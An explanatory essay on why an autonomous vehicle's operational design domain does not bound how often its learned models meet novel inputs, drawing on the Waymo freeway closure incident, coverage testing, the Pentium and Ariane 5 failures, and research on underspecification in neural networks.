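# Why bounding a learned model's inputs does not bound the novelty it meets

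## What an operating envelope is

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a machine's maker, or the authority that licenses it, allows it to run. *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo filed with the state of California, covers freeways, city streets and most other roads inside a mapped area, at any speed limit and any hour, in rain and in fog. It rules out driverless running only when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, as KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The filing covers freeways, and snow almost never settles on that part of the Bay, so as far as the public filing shows, every declared condition still held.

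Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the recall that followed to "unusual circumstances" and did not explain why the cars went in. A learned component may have misjudged the scene, a map may have been out of date, or a programmer's rule may have been wrong. The incident is evidence that a car can go wrong while meeting every condition on its list, but it doesn't yet show which part of the car's software was at fault.

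### From flight limits to the operational design domain

The idea is most familiar from aviation. Each aircraft type has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which a pilot may fly it. The wing stalls if the aircraft flies too slowly, and the structure may start to flutter if it flies too fast. Between those speeds, the pilot must also limit the load, because a tight turn or a sharp pull-up multiplies the force on the wings. Designers of airliners typically plan for a force of about two and a half times the aircraft's weight. These limits form a closed outline on a chart of speed against load, and the pilot's job is to stay inside it. Instruments can measure both speed and load in flight.

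Automated driving adopted the idea under the name operational design domain, or ODD. The definition nearly everyone uses is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a document from the engineers' association SAE International that is usually called J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and a requirement that some feature of the road or the traffic be present or absent. BSI, the British standards body, copies the core of the definition into its vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), and ISO standards and the European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles use nearly the same words. California's regulation lists area, road type, speed range and environmental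 conditions, then leaves the list open with "other domain constraints".

An ODD records the conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. Evidence that the car does work in those conditions has to come from somewhere else. SAE International's 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* includes a notice that the document is not a safety standard.

Under J3016, a driving feature is designed to work only when all the conditions in its ODD hold at once, so a single failed condition puts the car outside the ODD. J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the top two differ in their ODDs. A level 4 system, such as Waymo's, drives without human help inside a limited domain, while a level 5 system would do so wherever a person could drive.

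The table compares Waymo's declaration with a sample ODD from J3016 for an imagined feature that drives only on freeways in slow traffic.

| Condition | Waymo in California | SAE International's sample feature |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways | Fully access-controlled freeways only |
| Speed | All speed limits | Low-speed traffic |
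| Weather | Rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless running on widespread snow or ice | Fair |
| Time of day | All hours | No entry |
| Area | Inside an approved map | No entry |
| Lane markings | No entry | Good |
| Construction | No entry | None |

A car with the sample feature would have left its domain on reaching the work zone at Burlingame, but Waymo's cars were still within their stated domain. Waymo reserves the right to tighten the operating parameters for some or all of its cars at certain hours, in certain weather or around certain road features, but its public statement does not list those adjustments.

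### What an envelope is for

*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance for the car industry from the University of York, starts with why a car has limits. Some limits come from perception, since a camera may work badly when bright sun strikes it at an angle. Others come from the driving itself, since ice lengthens the stopping distance. The maker writes these limits down and must then show that the car drives safely within them, detects when it is outside them, and then reaches a safe state. If the maker cannot show that the car is safe within the limits, the remedy is to narrow them.

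Narrowing the conditions a vehicle operates in can make it much easier to automate. SAE International points to airport shuttles and people movers, which have run without drivers for decades. They follow a fixed course behind physical barriers, so their designers didn't have to account for cyclists. Designers have to account for far more on open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather, and they use the ODD to work out how much.

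Testers work from the same list, since the situations a vehicle can run into depend on its ODD. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing, gives the examples of a low-speed shuttle on set urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for dry, four-lane divided roads. Tests of the motorway system can leave out zebra crossings. According to Hawkins, engineers also use the ODD to decide which simulated environments to build and to judge whether a dataset covers the conditions the car will face. Waymo enters new places in steps, with closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

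For whoever operates the car, the envelope marks when to stop. Under J3016, a level 4 system that leaves its ODD brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which might mean pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lamps and summoning roadside assistance. Waymo's filing describes a similar capability. But leaving the ODD can trigger a stop only if a listed condition fails. A closed lane on a permitted freeway violates none of the conditions on Waymo's list, so the car would need some other reason to stop.

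Regulators can widen or narrow an operating envelope. An earlier permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Waymo to drive in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or less, and in rain and light fog. By March 2025 the DMV had removed the limits on speed and fog. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), approved a passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle. After the November closures the DMV added a freeway restriction to the permit, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

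All of this depends on a good list of conditions. Hawkins warns that the assurance process may miss a condition nobody wrote down, which may later emerge as an unforeseen hazard. Published checklists help. One from the US road-safety regulator draws on more than 50 sources, and another, from the University of Waterloo, divides atmospheric conditions alone into temperature, visibility, wind, clouds, precipitation and other obscuration. An international specification for the format, *Road Vehicles*, arranges conditions in a hierarchy that includes both static and dynamic attributes. But Hawkins notes that none of these checklists is meant to guarantee completeness, and a very detailed ODD can become too large to work with. The advice is to start with broad conditions and refine them where more detail turns out to affect the vehicle.

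One item in a checklist by Koopman and Fratrik, which Hawkins cites, calls for the expected distribution of things in the environment, including rare ones such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Unlike an ordinary ODD entry, which is a yes-or-no test, a distribution describes how often things happen, and these frequencies matter a great deal for software that learns from examples.

### Learned models and their data

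A programmer writing software by hand specifies rules, such as braking when the gap to the car ahead falls below a set distance. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that a computer has fitted to data. A modern model can have millions or billions of parameters.

Take a component whose job is to decide, from one camera image, whether the lane ahead is open. Its developers collect images and label each one "open" or "closed". This collection is the training data. They then run a procedure that adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, so that the model's answers come closer to the labels. With x_i for an image, y_i for its label, n for the number of images and θ for the parameters, the procedure looks for values of θ that make this average small:

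(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(x_i; θ), y_i )

Here f is the model and ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. Nobody writes a rule about traffic cones, so if the model treats them as a sign of closure, it learned to because that lowered the average ℓ.

A low average error on the training data says little about how a model will do on new images, since a model with enough parameters can memorise its examples. Developers therefore set some labelled images aside before training. The error on this held-out test set is a fair estimate of the error on further images from the same source. Here "the same source" means that the new images follow the training distribution, which is how often each kind of input, such as a sunny morning, a wet night or a closed lane, appears in the data.

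The estimate is also an average, so rare cases barely affect it. If one image in 10,000 shows a closed freeway lane, a test set of 10,000 images will contain one such image on average, and has about a 37 percent chance of containing none. A model that got every closed lane wrong and everything else right would be 99.99 percent accurate in the long run.

An input is in-domain if it satisfies every condition of the declared envelope, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a source unlike the training data. Engineers check the first against a written list and the second against a body of data, so an input can be both in-domain and out-of-distribution, or neither. A lane closure at night on a permitted freeway is in-domain even if the developers never collected a picture of one. A street in a city where the company has no permit is outside the domain, even if it looks just like thousands of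 streets in the training data. (Machine-learning papers blur this distinction by using "in-domain" for anything that resembles the training data.) Being out-of-distribution is also a matter of degree. An input can be extremely rare under a distribution without being impossible, and nobody has a precise way to separate very rare inputs from those outside the distribution.

### The question

An operating envelope limits the conditions that the people who wrote it described. Does it also limit how often the model meets new inputs? An input is new to the model if the training data did not settle what the model does on it, whether or not a person would find it odd.

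Write E for the set of inputs that satisfy the envelope and N for the set of inputs that are new to the model. Keeping a car inside its ODD keeps its inputs in E. A safety engineer also wants to know P(N | E), the share of in-envelope inputs arriving in operation that are new to the model, and how bad the result is when one arrives. The definition of E does not refer to the training data, so a small, well-drawn E does not reliably make P(N | E) small, and checks on the map, the weather and the road type give only limited assurance about the model. Any link between E and N must come from how the developers collected the training data and what the model learned from it.

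Some people argue that driverless fleets show that envelopes work. The California State Assembly counted 61.5 million miles driven by Waymo from 2023 on, and the company says its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and sharply reduces injury crashes. On this view, the cars mostly handle whatever novelty gets past the envelope.

Others argue that an envelope makes testing seem more complete than it is. Testers can check every listed condition without knowing what the next camera image will look like or how often unusual combinations of conditions will occur. They also argue that a large mileage total consists mostly of common cases.

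## How envelopes support the testing of hand-written software

With hand-written software, a tester can read the program and work out which inputs it handles in the same way. Limiting the inputs then limits the number of different cases to test. Take a ten-line speed limiter for a van, with a declared range of 0 to 130 km/h:

```
LIMIT = 100
def limiter(speed):
    # declared range: 0 to 130 km/h, whole numbers
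    if speed < LIMIT - 5:
        throttle = "driver"
    elif speed <= LIMIT:
        throttle = "hold"
    else:
        throttle = "cut"
    return throttle
```

The driver controls the throttle below 95 km/h, the program holds it steady from 95 to 100, and the program cuts it above 100. The 131 permitted speeds therefore fall into three classes. The first branch treats every speed below 95 the same way, so a test at 40 also shows what will happen at every other speed up to 94. Testers call grouping inputs this way equivalence partitioning. Three tests, for instance at 40, 97 and 115, run every line of the program.

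Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `<=` in the sixth line, the program would go wrong only at a speed of 100, and all three tests would still pass. Boundary-value testing therefore adds tests on both sides of each edge, here at 94, 95, 100 and 101, and at the ends of the declared range, 0 and 130. Without a declared range, the tester would also have to ask what the program does with a reading of −5 or 4,000.

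A tester could simply run all 131 speeds, and that would settle the matter even if the limiter were a learned model. Partitioning is needed when there are too many inputs to list. If the limiter accepted fractional speeds in the usual 64-bit format, there would be more than four billion billion values between 0 and 130, but the program would still have three branches and a similar handful of tests would do. (With several inputs the classes multiply, and testers may settle for t-way testing, which covers every combination of a few conditions at a time.)

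The method depends on reading the branches correctly. If a line in the first branch divided by `speed - 60`, the program would fail at 60 and at no other speed in its class. A test at 40 would miss the failure, but someone reading the code could see the line and split the class.

### Requirements and structural coverage

Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, developers should trace code to written requirements, such as "above 100 km/h, the limiter shall cut the throttle". *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes how testers then check coverage in two steps. They first confirm that their tests cover every requirement. Then they run those tests and record which parts of the code ran, which is called structural coverage. If some code never ran, either someone left out a requirement or the program does something that nobody specified.

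Measuring which lines of code the tests run can expose faults that random testing would almost never reach. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program with a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it, but a coverage tool would show at once that the tests had never run the faulty line.

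Structural coverage comes in several strengths. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, and branch coverage requires them to take every branch. The most demanding of the common measures is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires evidence that each condition in a decision has an independent effect on the outcome. Suppose the van cuts the throttle if it is over the limit and the limiter is on, or if a sensor has a fault. Four tests are enough:

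| Test | Over the limit | Limiter on | Sensor fault | Throttle cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the speed, and the outcome changes, so the speed condition affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the switch, and tests 3 and 4 for the sensor. In this form, MC/DC needs at least N + 1 tests for N conditions, according to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025). Ten conditions could take as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC when running every combination is impractical. Hayhurst explains in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* how certifiers can check it by hand for level A software, the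 most critical class in aviation.

### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

A neural network is a learned model that computes in layers. In a common design, each layer does this:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, W and b are parameters fitted in training, and the maximum replaces any negative result with zero. Each number in h is the output of one neuron, and h becomes the input to the next layer. The inference code, which is the program that runs a trained network, repeats this step for each layer.

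A picture of an open lane and a picture of a closed lane go through the same lines of that program in the same order. The program stores what the model learned about lanes as data, in W and b. A tester who reads the code can't tell which images will get the same answer, and the code contains no decision about lanes for MC/DC to cover. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of draft aviation guidelines for learned components, likewise notes that engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements but cannot directly trace the low-level design that training produces.

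Pei and colleagues compared code coverage with neuron activation in 15 networks. In most of them, a single random input ran every line of code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. With ten random inputs, every line ran in every network, but the share of neurons that exceeded a fairly high threshold at least once ranged from 0.3 percent, in a network that classified photographs, to 33.1 percent, in one that recognized handwritten digits. In three networks that steered a car, it was between 2.5 and 3.9 percent.

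A tester could try to recover equivalence classes from inside the network. In the design above, the network applies the same linear formula to all inputs that switch the same neurons on and off. But 1,000 neurons allow up to 2^1000 such patterns, and two images with the same pattern can still get different answers.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. They reasoned that each neuron tends to respond to a particular feature, so a neuron that stays below the threshold throughout testing may belong to a learned rule that no test has exercised. They found some evidence for this in a small digit-reading network, where about 84 neurons were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons,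 while images of different digits shared about 46.

The testing tool DeepXplore starts from a real input and several networks trained for the same task. It alters the input step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate inactive neurons. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. The tool found thousands of errors. In one, a steering network correctly turned left for a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

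The errors were real, but it is less clear that neuron coverage helped to find them. Pei and colleagues ran the digit search three times with neuron coverage and three times without it. With it, the altered images were more varied, but the number of disagreements fell every time, from 871 to 776 in the first run. They argue that the search was repeating the same underlying fault less often, which is plausible, but a count of disagreements can't confirm it.

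Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage expose more errors. They took two standard methods for altering images so that a network errs, and added a term to activate more neurons. This gave them 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors exposed, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 results.

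*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from the deliberate search for errors and had little to do with the coverage achieved along the way. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that retraining models on tests chosen for coverage raised coverage but did not improve the models' quality.

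Researchers responded with new measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of MC/DC for neurons. NLC (2023), one of the most prominent, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes both original tests. NLC's designers had proposed counting only the tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42 percent in Kim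 and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so there is no score at which a tester can stop.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to older language models such as BERT and Llama-2. They made small changes to the text of 5,000 inputs that a model had handled correctly. Some changes caused errors and others were harmless. When a model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did. The inputs that caused errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than the harmless ones, which suggests that coverage is a weak indicator of faults. The coverage measures were better indicators of variety, and in 30 of 33 configurations they reflected how well a test suite covered the different categories of input.

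Harel-Canada and colleagues point to evidence that code coverage, too, may not correlate with finding defects. But avionics testers also use it to find code without a requirement, which works only if someone can state the purpose of each piece of code. A neuron that stays inactive during testing doesn't point to a missing requirement, because nobody writes requirements for individual neurons.

### Hand-made designs that failed

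Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, was supposed to divide any two numbers in the permitted format, but it failed well inside that declared range. The division circuit looked up each digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 cells, and five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0. Only about one in 9 billion random divisions reached a faulty cell. Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, noticed wrong answers in 1994, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024).

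The cause of the missing entries is still in dispute. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's explanation that a faulty script left them out, and also reports a rival account that someone wrongly proved the chip would never use them. The 2024 article, based on a microscopic examination of the chip, argues that the designers misplaced one boundary of the table and so left out 16 cells, 11 of them harmlessly.

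*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) explains how testing missed the fault. Testers may try to exercise every part of a design that an input can reach, but they won't test a part they wrongly believe is unreachable. Pratt also shows how much the error rate depends on which permitted inputs the chip receives. When a program divided whole numbers below 100, each reduced by one millionth, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. These inputs are as much inside the chip's envelope as random numbers are.

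Once engineers knew about the fault, they could work out which divisions it affected. Tim Coe, a chip designer, reconstructed the division method from the wrong answers and traced the errors to particular table cells. Two other engineers wrote a workaround that recognises the risky divisors and rescales both numbers before dividing. According to Pratt, a Pentium with this precaution never divides wrongly. Intel's repair filled every unused cell of the table with 2, so that no division could read a cell mistakenly left empty.

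The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, failed because engineers had moved working software into a new envelope. The rocket veered off course after about 37 seconds, broke up and exploded. Its guidance units ran software carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the active guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a moment earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

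The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the decisions behind this. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that overflowed, because they believed physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values small. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

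The Board also criticised the unit's specification for omitting the operating restrictions that followed from its design, and said that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for mission-critical devices. Ariane 5 is therefore a good argument for envelopes, because an engineer could have read the limit of 32,767 from the code, written it down and compared it with the new trajectory. A neural network's parameters contain no comparable number to copy into a specification.

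### What testing alone can establish

Even a perfectly drawn envelope leaves a statistical problem. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot show that any software is as reliable as life-critical systems need it to be. Designers of such systems typically aim for a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 on a mission of one to ten hours. Write p for the chance that the program fails on a single input, K for the number of inputs per hour and t for the length of the mission in hours. The chance of at least one failure is then

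1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

For a program that receives ten inputs a second, a target of 10^−9 over ten hours requires p to be no more than about 2.8 × 10^−15. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. A tester running 10,000 copies would still expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, and Butler and Finelli note that the problem is harder if it doesn't.

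Fixing bugs as testers find them doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from one experimental program, in which each repair lowered the failure rate, and extended the trend to the target. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". But Butler and Finelli allow that testers can reach the target for a system that rarely receives inputs, if they can run the tests much faster than real time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all of them.

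The waiting times do not depend on what is inside the program, so hand-written code such as the speed limiter has no advantage over a neural network when testers treat both as black boxes. However, the source code gives testers a reason to extend the result of a passed test to inputs they never ran, and other people can check that reason. If the reason is wrong, as it was at Intel, engineers can find the mistake and work out which other inputs it affects. For a network that judges whether a lane is open, testers have a list of images it got right and an average error on held-out data, but neither explains why a correct answer on one closed lane should carry over to another.

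## How an input inside the envelope can be new to the model

To decide whether a camera image x lies inside the envelope E, an engineer describes it with a few named variables, such as road type, hour and rainfall, and compares the values with the permitted ones. Write v(x) for that description and A for the set of permitted descriptions:

E = { x : v(x) is in A }

A camera image x contains millions of numbers and its description v(x) contains perhaps a dozen, so a vast number of different images share one description. The engineer cannot infer from x being in E how much of the training data resembled x. Membership in E also does not limit which properties of the image the fitted model f responds to.

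Training also involves arbitrary choices. One is the random seed, a number that typically determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which the computer goes through the examples. A developer who trains again with a different seed gets a different model, often with almost the same held-out error. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Write F* for that set of models. An input is new to the model if members of F* give different answers on it:

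N = { x : f(x) ≠ g(x) for some f and g in F* }

The developers happened to get f, but they could as easily have got g, and they could not have used their test set to find out which was right about x. Novelty in this sense is a matter of degree, and developers can estimate it by retraining the model many times and counting how often the copies disagree. Even an image from the same source as the training data can be new. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a network on a standard collection of small photographs, and only 36.2 percent of them classified one particular test photograph correctly.

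It is possible to say what would keep such disagreements rare. Suppose f and g each have an error rate of at most ε on data from the training source. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2ε of that data. Now suppose that no kind of input is more than k times as common in operation as it was in training. Then, in operation,

P(f and g disagree) ≤ 2kε

Two lane models that are each 99.9 percent accurate disagree on at most 0.2 percent of images from the training source. If k is 5, they disagree on at most 1 percent of images on the road. This guarantee is useful, but the definition of E does not limit k. If a kind of image appears on the road but never appeared in the training data, k is infinite and the guarantee no longer limits how often the models disagree on the road.

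An input inside the envelope can be new because the developers had little data like it, because it differs from their data in a way the envelope doesn't cover, or because the data fitted more than one rule. These causes often overlap.

### Where the data are thin

For a single number, such as the speed in the van's limiter, two readings at the ends of the range surround every value between them. In higher dimensions, the convex hull plays the role of that range. It contains every weighted average of the data points. For pins stuck in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A large dataset surrounds the images a car will meet in this sense only if those images fall inside the dataset's convex hull.

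Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that it almost never does. They treat an image as a point with one coordinate for each of its numbers. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, they state that a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull of the existing ones, as d grows, if the sample is smaller than

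2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, 2^50 / 100 is about 11 trillion samples. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about a million training images, each with 150,528 dimensions in the form used.

Even 11 trillion is far too low. A sample of very roughly 2^(d/2) points is large enough for one of them to fall inside the hull of the others, but a new point still has almost no chance of doing so, because the hull fills so little of the ball. The hull of n points in a ball always fits inside n smaller balls, each with a diameter running from the centre of the large ball to one of the points. Each smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large one, and therefore at most 1/2^d of its volume, so the hull fills at most n/2^d of the large ball. In 100 dimensions, the hull of 11 trillion points fills less than one part in 10^17 of the ball. For a new point to have an even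 chance of landing inside, the sample would need at least 2^99 points, or about 6 × 10^29. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (2019) shows that the number needed grows faster than exponentially, roughly as (d/2)^(d/2), which is about 10^85 for 100 dimensions.

An input inside the envelope can be new to the model because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5 percent of the radius contains 99.4 percent of the volume.

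Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs, which are not spread evenly through a ball. They cut out small patches or shrank the images, and found that the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they kept more dimensions. The same happened with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from each image. When they used 10 of the 512 numbers in one network's embedding, 90 percent of ImageNet test images were inside the hull. With 20 numbers the share was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent.

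A model can handle an input outside the hull correctly, an objection that Balestriero and colleagues raise themselves. Good networks classify most ImageNet test images correctly, even though practically all of these images lie outside the hull. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) accepts that the images lie outside but maintains that networks may still essentially interpolate, since images and the activity inside networks lie in spaces of much lower dimension. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull even with 64 features, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited".

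The objection is right, and it makes the hull a poor measure of novelty. Test images come from the same source as the training images, and copies of a good network give the same answer for most of them. But the geometry does mean that a safety engineer can't argue that the model must be reliable throughout E because the training data surround E. Doing well on a new image depends on what the model learned from training images that are similar in some relevant way, and there may not be any.

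The training data can include few examples of some permitted inputs without anyone noticing, since rare cases barely affect the average error. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on data with nobody in a certain type of clothing. The domain includes every pedestrian on city streets, so a person in that clothing is inside it but new to the detector. Permitted conditions also combine in far more ways than anyone can collect data for.

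### What the envelope does not name

Two images can have the same description v(x) but differ in paint, posture or reflections. The model receives the pixels and can respond to any of these differences. Madala and Do imagine a collision with a pedestrian in a reflective costume, which the engineers had not considered because they had never seen one. They also describe a model that recognises a traffic sign in one video frame and misses it in the next. The road, the weather and the hour are the same in both frames, so an envelope written in those terms cannot distinguish them, and the engineers may not know why the model missed the sign.

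Ryan and McDermid's 2024 position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argues that a network's actual operating domain differs from the one people wrote down for it. In their example, a widely used object detector detected a bus in a photograph of street art on a building. Buildings are ordinary in a city, but the usual lists of conditions don't cover what someone has painted on them.

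Ryan and McDermid first explain why envelopes work for other equipment. Engineers build a physical component for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator understands the conditions in much the same way as the designers did, and can notice when they no longer hold. Neither safeguard exists for a network that processes arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are hard for people, but quite different conditions may be hard for the network. Ryan and McDermid conclude that relying too heavily on the human description of the conditions leads to false confidence, and that a more detailed description, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes".

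The paper proposes that engineers examine the trained network to find out where it works, translate the result into terms a safety analyst can use, and then design monitors and other protections around the gaps. It recommends retraining only if a gap is dangerous and nothing else could deal with it more effectively, since each retraining may move the gaps. It describes the feasibility of this approach as uncertain. The paper contains no experiment, and one misread wall can't show how common such errors are. But it correctly identifies what is missing, which is a description of the domain in terms of what the model responds to.

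### Distinctions the data left open

Even a large training set can fit more than one rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to sort strings of up to 40 brackets into true and false. The one million training strings fit two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The string `(()())` passes both rules and `(()))` fails both. No training string passed the counting rule but failed the nesting rule, as `())(()` does.

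All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kinds. On 1,000 strings where the rules conflict, some models followed the counting rule almost perfectly and others mostly followed the nesting rule. A small group relied only on the first bracket, although they did not do this on familiar strings. The number of layers and the training settings affected which rule a model learned, and among deeper models the random seed did too. If the envelope is "any string of up to 40 brackets", all the conflicting strings are inside it.

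Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow from its internal activity on familiar strings alone. Models with components that tracked whether the brackets were properly nested usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. This is a small step towards the interrogation that Ryan and McDermid want, but the researchers already knew the candidate rules for this task, and nobody has such a list for street scenes.

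D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic to show the same ambiguity in a model with only two parameters. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.5 and D = 4, the rate is 0.25 per day. With β = 0.35 and D = 10, it is also 0.25. Early case counts look the same in both epidemics, but the first peaks with about 15 percent of the population infected at once and the second with about 36 percent. A forecaster can't tell which is under way by fitting the early data more carefully, and needs outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

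D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in practical systems by retraining models with small changes, usually only to the random seed. They checked that the copies did about equally well on held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. If the training data had rewarded the wrong behaviour, all the copies should share the defect, so differences between copies suggest that the data did not determine the behaviour.

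They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had first been trained on about 300 million images. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

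| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of different copies of ResNet-50 were spread more than 20 times as widely on pixelated images as on the originals, and a copy's score on the originals did not predict its rank on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet the copies' overall scores hardly varied, but two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51 percent of the images, compared with 25 percent of ImageNet images of the same kinds of object. (Part of the increase comes from images that both copies get wrong in different ways.) For BiT the figures were 25 and 9 percent. BiT also doubled the accuracy on ObjectNet, so a larger model with more data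 can fill many of the gaps, contrary to what Ryan and McDermid suggest, though its copies still disagree.

The medical results are closer to what a safety engineer would meet. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. An envelope that specified "retinal photographs" would have admitted both sets of images. The evidence from a model that classifies skin conditions is weak, because only one of the four skin types examined showed more variation than chance easily explains.

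Fifteen models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records had similar scores on ordinary test data. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between models. A model trained without any time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test data, so the developers could have prevented the models from relying on the time of day without losing accuracy on that data.

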